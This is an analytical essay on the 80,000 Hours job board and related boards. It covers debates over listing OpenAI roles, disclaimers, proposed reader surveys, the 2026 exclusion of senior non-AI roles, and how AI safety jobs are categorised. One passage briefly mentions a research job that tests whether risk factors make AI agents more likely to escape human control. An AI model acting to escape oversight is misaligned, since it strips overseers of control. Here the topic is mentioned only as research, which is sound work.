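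The departures are real evidence, especially when people resign because they have lost confidence in a company. But public statements could mislead in either direction, because people quietly doing useful work have little reason to write about it, and the agreements discouraged unhappy former employees from speaking. Raemon acknowledged that he respected some people still at OpenAI, and he was only weakly confident that Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of the former employees he had cited, would object to the board's listings as they stood.

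In the earlier discussion of Remmelt's criticism, another commenter gave reasons to have safety researchers at AI companies even if managers ignored them. The researchers could learn what the companies were doing, talk to colleagues about the dangers, report serious wrongdoing, and already be in place if a company's internal politics changed. Remmelt said that whistleblowing was the crux for him. He could still believe that employees' presence did more good than harm if they exposed bad practices, but otherwise he didn't see what their conversations with colleagues would achieve.

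### Who needs to see the listing

Elizabeth, another commenter, questioned whether someone would need 80,000 Hours to tell them about a job at OpenAI, even if they could do valuable safety work there. OpenAI is so well known that she would doubt the suitability of a safety researcher who had discovered its jobs only through the board.

She thought a listing would mostly affect people who knew about OpenAI but were unsure whether to apply, and that 80,000 Hours' apparent approval might persuade them to. Disclaimers could even make this worse, because readers might conclude that a job listed despite such serious warnings must be exceptionally good.

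Kaufman largely accepted that the right people for OpenAI's safety jobs already know about them. He didn't object to removing the listings on these grounds, but he didn't think leaving them up would do much harm either. In that case, the board gives those people little new information, and most of those who apply would have applied anyway.

Elizabeth's argument is weaker for security jobs, which she explicitly excluded. A security engineer at a bank may have heard of OpenAI without thinking of it as a place to work. Barnes's case for these jobs also depends least on the company's motives, so they are the easiest AI company listings to defend.

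Readers who know a company may also not know that it has a suitable vacancy this week. In the discussion of Cale's complaint, one reader was grateful to see jobs from many employers in one place instead of signing up for alerts from each. He worked at the Confederation of British Industry, a business lobby group, and mentioned a colleague who had left it to run the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government body. Few people looking for high-impact work would have thought of the lobby group as a first step. Readers learn much more from a listing for an employer like that than from one for OpenAI, which is a good reason for a board to use its space on less familiar employers.

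### Publishing harsh judgements

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, compared 80,000 Hours to a rating agency. He argued that an agency that can't publish bad ratings fails at its main task, and he thought the movement had already done great harm by lending credibility to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. He wanted the board to be able to warn that a workplace might be miserable and adversarial while still recommending the job.

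In a draft note on OpenAI, Habryka compared working there to joining a large tobacco company to reduce the harm from its products. He acknowledged that the company had safety teams but called its work on dangerous AI substantially harmful. He advised readers against almost every job there outside safety and computer security. He admitted that the draft was a bit too edgy.

Cotton-Barratt agreed with much of the rating agency comparison but worried that readers, who expect some courtesy in public, might take such blunt language to mean something even worse than its author intended. Cotton-Barratt also worried that if 80,000 Hours told people to treat OpenAI as a hostile workplace, OpenAI might become suspicious of anyone who came from the board, and applicants might feel they had to hide how they found the job. Habryka replied that 80,000 Hours should give its honest opinion and accept any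 retaliation, and he firmly opposed telling applicants to hide anything.

Cotton-Barratt also objected on substance that the board shouldn't sound certain that OpenAI's work was harmful when thoughtful people disagreed about whether to pause AI or speed it up. In his own version, he wrote that helping the company with its mission was not obviously good, and he kept the tobacco comparison as one that might be appropriate. Habryka disagreed with this version but considered it defensible. Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, pointed out that the new paragraph could apply equally well to Anthropic. Cotton-Barratt said he would keep Habryka's criticisms of OpenAI in particular.

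The two drafts show that a board can include serious criticism and still be courteous. Independence may be the harder problem. Caleb had heard from 80,000 Hours staff that they avoided sorting jobs by how much they endorsed the employer, mainly because of their relationships with the organisations. This account is second-hand, but such relationships would be a poor reason for a rating agency to withhold a rating.

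Some commenters wanted a firmer rule. Elizabeth thought a job board shouldn't list companies that had withheld pay their employees had already earned, at least not without saying so. Kaufman opposed fixed bans because a very valuable job might have serious drawbacks. An important government post, for example, might pay badly. Elizabeth answered that people know about low pay before they accept a job, whereas OpenAI had misled its staff about important terms. A prominent warning would address part of her objection, but she doubted that applicants could trust OpenAI to keep any agreement.

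Geoffrey Miller went further and wanted the movement to stigmatise the whole industry, Anthropic included, to make it harder for the companies to hire and raise money. That strategy would be hard to combine with listing even the companies' safety jobs. Another commenter, Ben Millwood, doubted that OpenAI cared whether it was on the board. Raemon agreed that delisting OpenAI wouldn't give anyone bargaining power over it. He wanted it delisted mainly to give people a more accurate picture of the company.

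### Disclaimers or two sections

Cotton-Barratt proposed splitting the board into a section only for organisations that 80,000 Hours was happy to endorse and a larger one for any job that might do good. He preferred to keep the larger section off the 80,000 Hours site, or at least under another name. The FAQ would explain that absence from the smaller section didn't mean an organisation was bad.

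Kaufman suggested a different split, which he would support if many readers turned out to misunderstand the listings. Jobs that would probably do a lot of good whoever got them would appear by default. Readers would have to click to see jobs that were good only for certain people.

These proposals would treat some jobs differently. If Barnes is right that almost any competent security engineer at OpenAI makes the world safer, Kaufman's rule could put security engineering jobs there in the default list. Cotton-Barratt's rule would put them in the larger section because of the employer. Cotton-Barratt's rule deals more directly with implied endorsement, but Kaufman's gives better advice about individual jobs.

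Habryka liked the idea of different sections but warned against leaving out good jobs just because they were embarrassing or complicated to explain. Readers might then think they were seeing the most impactful jobs, when they were seeing only those that 80,000 Hours didn't mind being associated with. Lucie Philippon proposed removing OpenAI's logo and replacing its name in search results with something like "Harmful frontier AI Lab". Caleb found the proposed name too adversarial, and Raemon didn't think either change made sense.

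A split would probably do more than a disclaimer because it changes what people see without requiring them to read anything. It could also spread clicks more widely. Suppose AI companies get 30 of every 100 clicks, and their jobs move to a section that only a fifth of readers open. If nothing else changes, they would get six clicks to everyone else's 70, and their share would fall from 30% to about 8%. This would be a loss if the hidden jobs were among the best on the board. Staff would also have to judge every employer, and a new nonprofit might end up in the larger section because nobody had time to assess it.

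### A survey that could change minds

Two commenters described evidence that would change their views. Cotton-Barratt said he would be surprised, and would think better of the current approach, if a survey found that fewer than about 10% of people browsing the board thought 80,000 Hours was "kind of endorsing" the organisations. Kaufman would support splitting the board if many readers were newcomers who paid little attention to disclaimers and expected anyone who took a listed job to do a lot of good. None of the commenters reported running such a survey.

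Cotton-Barratt's point is about the employer, so the survey could ask readers whether 80,000 Hours thinks OpenAI does more good than harm overall. Kaufman's is about the job, so the survey could ask what 80,000 Hours expects to happen if a typical qualified person takes the job. It would also help to ask about a nonprofit that 80,000 Hours supports, since readers who give the same answer for both employers are probably not taking in the warnings.

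The survey should reach people who have just used the board, including newcomers, and not only the organisation's followers on social media. Respondents should browse normally and then answer from memory, because if they could look back at the listing, they might notice a disclaimer they would usually skip.

A few hundred answers would be enough unless the result was close to 10%. If 5% of readers inferred an endorsement, about 75 answers would put the upper end of the margin of error below 10%, but if 8% did, it would take about 700. The board has enough traffic that it could collect either number.

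80,000 Hours could also use the survey to compare designs by randomly showing readers no disclaimer, the current one or a board split into two sections. With about 290 people in each group, the survey would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 20% in the share who inferred an endorsement. 80,000 Hours could also record how many people in each group clicked through to AI companies. If a warning changed what readers believed but not where they clicked, 80,000 Hours would know that a clearer disclaimer was not enough to change where people apply.

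## Listing rules that favour some causes and research agendas

Excluding a whole cause affects many more employers than delisting one AI company. In July 2026, 80,000 Hours stopped listing mid-career and senior roles in global health, animal welfare and climate change, but kept entry-level and junior ones. It changed nothing for biosecurity, nuclear security, building effective altruism or macrostrategy (research on the large-scale choices that could shape humanity's future).

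### From a higher bar to an exclusion

The decision extended a 2025 change of strategy. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016 but still covered many others. That year it decided to put its new effort into preparing for AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), which it thought companies could plausibly build by 2030. The job board would keep listing roles in other causes but hold them to a higher bar. Staff would judge work by how much it helped AI go well rather than how closely it was related to AI, so a job preventing pandemics could still qualify.

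80,000 Hours noted at the time that adding jobs in other causes took little time away from finding AI jobs, whereas writing articles on other causes did take time away from writing about AI. Saving staff time is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the 2026 exclusion. Staff had changed which jobs they were willing to recommend to experienced people.

Barnes, who made the decision, said that recent models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos had improved faster than he expected. He now thought it quite plausible that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on a huge scale, would arrive within five years, and quite likely that it would arrive by 2040. With so little time, he doubted that things would go well by default, and he thought too few people worked on AI safety, biosecurity and macrostrategy. Other causes would matter relatively more if AI progress levelled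 off, which he considered very unlikely. He thought that if transformative AI was close, even human health and animal welfare would depend mostly on how it went. He concluded that experienced people would do much more good in roles that dealt with transformative AI.

This argument doesn't require certainty about timing. Suppose a manager would do 4 units of good at a health charity whatever happens with AI. In an AI safety job she would do 10 units if transformative AI comes soon and 1 if it doesn't. The AI job is better if the chance of transformative AI coming soon is above one in three. But some critics say work in the other causes is much more tractable, meaning that effort more reliably produces results. If the AI job would do only 5 units of good if transformative AI comes soon, and still 1 if it doesn't, the chance has to be above three in four. 80,000 Hours accepts that the other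 work is more tractable but thinks the urgency and importance of AI outweigh this. It doesn't give numbers, so readers can't tell how close the comparison is.

Another objection is that some people are better suited to other causes. 80,000 Hours replies that fit usually depends on the type of role, since every cause needs operations, strategy and communications. That reply is more convincing for an operations manager than for a vet or a malaria specialist. AI safety employers may also turn down a charity director who has the right skills but doesn't know the field. 80,000 Hours concedes that any bar will exclude some people's best opportunity, but accepts this so that it can be clear about what it recommends.

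### Why the junior roles stayed

80,000 Hours kept the junior roles because they build career capital. It thinks many health and animal charities in the effective altruism movement teach people to match their confidence to the evidence and to weigh possible outcomes by their probability, habits it considers hard to learn elsewhere and very useful in AI work. It also planned to widen its criteria for early-career roles slightly.

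The board and the employer can therefore want different things from the same vacancy. A malaria charity may hope a junior analyst will stay for ten years, while 80,000 Hours hopes she will leave for an AI job. 80,000 Hours acknowledges this but thinks the listing still leaves the charities better off. That is probably true, unless many of the people hired this way leave just as they become useful.

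Keeping these roles makes more sense on Barnes's longer timeline than on his shorter one. Someone who starts a two-year junior job in 2026 would then have about three years left for AI work if transformative AI arrives in 2031, and 12 if it arrives in 2040.

According to 80,000 Hours, the number of roles in the affected causes has not dropped dramatically. Barnes, in *All of Conor Barnes 🔶's Comments + Replies*, broke down the board's 2025 roles in biosecurity, which the rule exempts, by experience. Of the 287 roles, 133 (46%) were only for mid-career or senior people, 113 (39%) were only for beginners or juniors, and the rest spanned several levels. If health, animal and climate roles had a similar mix, the rule would remove about half of them. Either these causes already had mostly junior listings, or the wider criteria made up for much of the loss, or 80,000 Hours does not consider a drop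 of that size dramatic.

### The 88% figure

Some people worried that the 2025 change would shrink the audience and so reduce attention to AI jobs too. 80,000 Hours responded with figures on what its users had clicked since the change.

| Roles the user clicked | Share of users |
|---|---:|
| Only or mostly relevant to transformative AI | About 88% |
| A balance | 4% |
| Only or mostly other roles | 8% |

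These figures suggest that few current users would leave, which is a reasonable answer to the worry about audience size. They are much weaker evidence of what users want, because people can only click on roles the board lists. If three-quarters of the roles were relevant to AI and every reader clicked on five at random, about 90% of readers would click mostly on AI-relevant roles even though they had no preference for them.

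The figures also start after the 2025 change, so they leave out anyone who had already gone elsewhere because of it. In 2024, AI safety and policy roles got only a quarter of the board's clicks. That share isn't directly comparable with the 88%, because it counts clicks instead of users and probably uses a narrower definition of an AI role, but the gap is a good reason not to treat 88% as a permanent feature of the audience. Comparing clicks per listing across causes, among roles that appeared equally high on the page, would measure preferences better.

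80,000 Hours said that a fall in engagement would not have been enough reason to keep listing roles it considered less promising.

### Objections to the wider change

The 2025 strategy had drawn a broader objection from a commenter named Rocky, who liked the new direction but wanted 80,000 Hours to pursue it through a separate organisation. The existing site had thirteen years of refinement, a strong position in search results and the trust of its readers, and Rocky thought smaller projects couldn't replace it quickly. Rocky also argued that short timelines make some other work more urgent, because if transformative AI is five years away, specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics need to do their best work now, whether or not they agree about AI.

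80,000 Hours replied that it might launch a separate site one day, but that it would still have to decide what to do with its current staff and website, which didn't convey how urgent it thought AI was. It agreed about nuclear and pandemic risks, and the July 2026 rule exempted both. It also admitted that a narrower focus might lose some of its traditional audience, which could reduce even its impact on AI.

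The reply leaves people who want senior jobs in global health or animal welfare without the board they used to rely on. 80,000 Hours accepts that it could be wrong about these jobs and that, on some reasonable views, they could do as much good as AI jobs. It cites arguments for humility by Marcus Davis, a co-founder of the research organisation Rethink Priorities.

### Arrangements with other boards

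80,000 Hours now links more prominently to the EA Opportunities Board, Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers, and has been coordinating with them so that they can keep supporting employers it used to help. A reader, Manuel Allgaier, had suggested such links in 2025. He also thought someone could combine the listings from 80,000 Hours, Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers on one site that favoured no cause, though this would only be worthwhile if enough people visited it.

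People with broader interests may find suitable roles on the EA Opportunities Board. On 30 May 2026 the *Effective altruism opportunities board* page had 179 entries in AI safety and policy, 134 in global health and development, 48 in animal welfare and 16 in climate change. The Centre for Effective Altruism states on the board that most of the opportunities listed come from 80,000 Hours and Probably Good, so the board may have lost one of its two main sources of senior health roles just as 80,000 Hours began sending it people who want those roles.

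Probably Good has advised organisers to send people mainly interested in AI safety to 80,000 Hours, and AI Safety Fundamentals has sent its readers there since closing its own job board. These referrals make sense if 80,000 Hours is better at judging AI safety jobs, but, like copied listings, they leave fewer independent checks on its choices.

### What counts as an AI safety job

Even a board that covers only AI safety has to decide which jobs count. The founder of AI Safety Careers asked readers how to handle jobs in evaluation infrastructure, model security, trust and safety, compliance, and training data. Any answer depends on beliefs about what makes AI dangerous and what would help, so none is neutral.

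| Borderline role | Reduces risk if | Does little if |
|---|---|---|
| Building systems for testing models | Companies or governments act on the results | Companies release the models anyway |
| Protecting models from theft | Thieves would be more dangerous than the developer | The developer is the main danger |
| Trust and safety, such as stopping users' abuse | Present misuse is serious, or tackling it prepares for worse | The main danger is AI pursuing its own aims |
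| Legal compliance | The law covers the most serious dangers | The law mostly covers other problems |
| Collecting human ratings to train models | Models that follow instructions are safer | Better behaviour mainly helps sales |

Two well-informed people could disagree about every row. Someone who mainly fears criminals with powerful tools might include the security job but reject the data job, while someone who fears that AI companies will lose control of their own systems might reject both.

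AI Safety Careers has broad listing criteria, which include risk and compliance work, technical roles at frontier AI companies, and legal or operational roles that support safer deployment. The site warns that "Not every role is a pure AI safety role" and tries to add a short note on each listing's relevance. In May 2026 its *AI Safety Jobs* page had 237 roles, including one managing cloud infrastructure for METR's tests of AI models. The founder had called this kind of job borderline, but including it is easy to defend because METR exists to test models.

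AI Safety Careers seems to categorise jobs partly by the words in their advertisements, and not only by what the work would achieve. Its compliance and risk management category included a "Legal & Compliance Tutor" at xAI, listed on the *Remote AI Safety Jobs* page at $45–$100 an hour. The tutor would label legal data to improve AI models at tasks such as analysing contracts. This could make xAI's product more useful to lawyers, but it is hard to see how it would help the company comply with the law. The same category included a job looking for security weaknesses in AI systems, although the site has a separate page for red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults.

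80,000 Hours would probably reject the xAI job. In 2025 Barnes wrote that it does not post jobs that improve AI capabilities at frontier companies. He also ruled out jobs that would do good only if the person did them badly. A broad board leaves more of these decisions to readers, which suits people who know the field but could mislead newcomers who assume that every listing is safety work. Adding a sentence to each borderline listing on how the job is supposed to reduce risk would help newcomers and let experts disagree.

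### Research agendas within AI safety

Excluding capabilities work while listing safety jobs at AI companies also involves a view about safety research. In a reply to Barnes, Geoffrey Miller argued that listing these safety jobs assumes people can, at least in principle, control AI far more capable than themselves. If they can't, he thought, the research only creates false confidence and encourages companies to go faster. On that view, an AI safety board should list jobs with campaigns to stop development near the top and leave out alignment research jobs at the companies.

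The table compares stated rules and listings on three boards. The figures for 80,000 Hours come from one day in 2026 and from its list of selected employers. The figures for the EA Opportunities Board are from 30 May 2026.

| Type of work | 80,000 Hours | EA Opportunities Board | AI Safety Careers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside AI companies | Safety, policy and security roles only | OpenAI 6, Anthropic 3 | Accepts technical roles at frontier companies |
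| Independent technical research | FAR.AI 17, Apollo 11, Redwood 5 | Apollo 9, FAR.AI 7 | Accepts alignment and evaluation roles |
| Theoretical alignment | Alignment Research Center on the list | Dovetail 2, Alignment Research Center 1 | Accepts alignment roles, no separate category for theory |
| Government policy | US government 15, UK government 14 | AI Security Institute 6 | Accepts governance and policy roles |
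| Campaigns for a pause | PauseAI and ControlAI not on the list | PauseAI 3 | Not mentioned in the criteria |

The numbers can't show which agenda a board favours, because they depend on how many suitable vacancies each employer had. 80,000 Hours tags many of its government roles with both biosecurity and AI, so the 29 government roles in the table aren't all about AI. It lists another 26 openings at American policy fellowships, with the same mix of subjects.

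Theoretical alignment uses mathematics to study how very capable AI might behave, often before anyone can build it. Few organisations do this work, so a handful of listings may fairly represent it. It can also be hard to separate from experimental work. In September 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism listed a research job at AIXI Labs that involved testing whether risk factors predicted by theory make AI agents more likely to escape human control. A board could file this job under theory or experiments, and the choice would change a count of jobs by research agenda.

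The boards differ most clearly on campaigns for a pause. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI. In March 2026 the EA Opportunities Board advertised PauseAI's part-time *Community Manager* job, and its labels included "direct high impact". A volunteer post helping newcomers at PauseAI had the same label. Effective Altruism New Zealand advertised a leading PauseAI job, *Organising Director*, with a deadline in November 2024. The advertisement was for someone who supported a pause but was open to other perspectives. Some boards in the movement evidently consider this work worth recommending.

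The absence of PauseAI and ControlAI from the 80,000 Hours list suggests but does not prove that the list favours some causes over others. A lack of vacancies would not necessarily keep an employer off the list, since it includes several organisations with no open roles. ControlAI also had vacancies in 2026, including *Exceptional Talent, United States*, which sought people in Washington to campaign for an international ban on developing dangerous superintelligence. But the list covers only selected employers, and the full board may have had jobs at both organisations. 80,000 Hours also includes other advocacy groups, such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, so it doesn't avoid campaigning in general.

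It also lists the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an AI pause. In January 2026 80,000 Hours' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* page had three open roles and described MIRI's current work as mostly policy and communications about the risks of smarter-than-human AI. Effective Altruism New Zealand's *Research Fellow, Technical Governance Team* page describes MIRI as working towards an AI pause. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first omits what MIRI wants governments to do, so a reader of that page who wants to work on a pause campaign, or to avoid one, could easily miss that MIRI runs one.

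### Whether readers and the field follow

A board's staff can publish a view without persuading readers, and persuaded readers may still not change what work the field does. An effect on readers and an effect on the field's work therefore need different evidence.

80,000 Hours announced its view about causes and changed its listings to match. The heading on its employer pages describes the employers as places with roles that could be promising "for helping AGI go well". It is less explicit about agendas within AI safety. It has a stated rule against listing capabilities jobs at frontier companies, but any preference against pause campaigns is only a guess from an incomplete list.

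It is much less clear whether readers adopt the view. Many of the 88% may have believed that AI was the most important problem before they opened the board. To find out more, 80,000 Hours could use the July 2026 change to see whether experienced users who used to click on health or animal jobs switch to AI jobs or stop visiting. A switch wouldn't prove that they had changed their minds, since they now have fewer other jobs to click on. 80,000 Hours could also ask them which problem they consider most important and compare their answers with those of similar people who use other boards.

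No direct evidence shows that these rules have moved people from one kind of work to another. Barnes has estimated that over 80% of senior hires in the effective altruism movement happen without a public advertisement, compared with something like 20% of junior hires. If 20% of senior hires start with an advertisement, and the 80,000 Hours board supplies a fifth of those (about its share of top candidates in its survey of employers), the board would account for about 4% of senior hires. The July 2026 rule removed senior roles but kept junior ones, for which a job board probably matters more. The rule's direct effect on who works in global health could therefore be small, although the announcement might influence people who never apply through the board.

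Health and animal charities could test for an effect by comparing their own records of applications for senior and junior posts before and after July 2026, because 80,000 Hours dropped only the senior listings. A fall in good senior applicants relative to junior ones would suggest the listings had mattered. The charities would have to allow for the wider criteria for early-career roles, which could exaggerate the difference, and for referrals to other boards, which could hide it. They would also need to find out where the missing applicants went, because someone who stops applying to a malaria charity hasn't necessarily moved into AI safety.

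Listings can also change because the field has changed. MIRI used to research the mathematical foundations of decision making and agency, but it now works mostly on policy and communications, so even a board that accepted every MIRI vacancy would list fewer MIRI theory jobs now than it once did.
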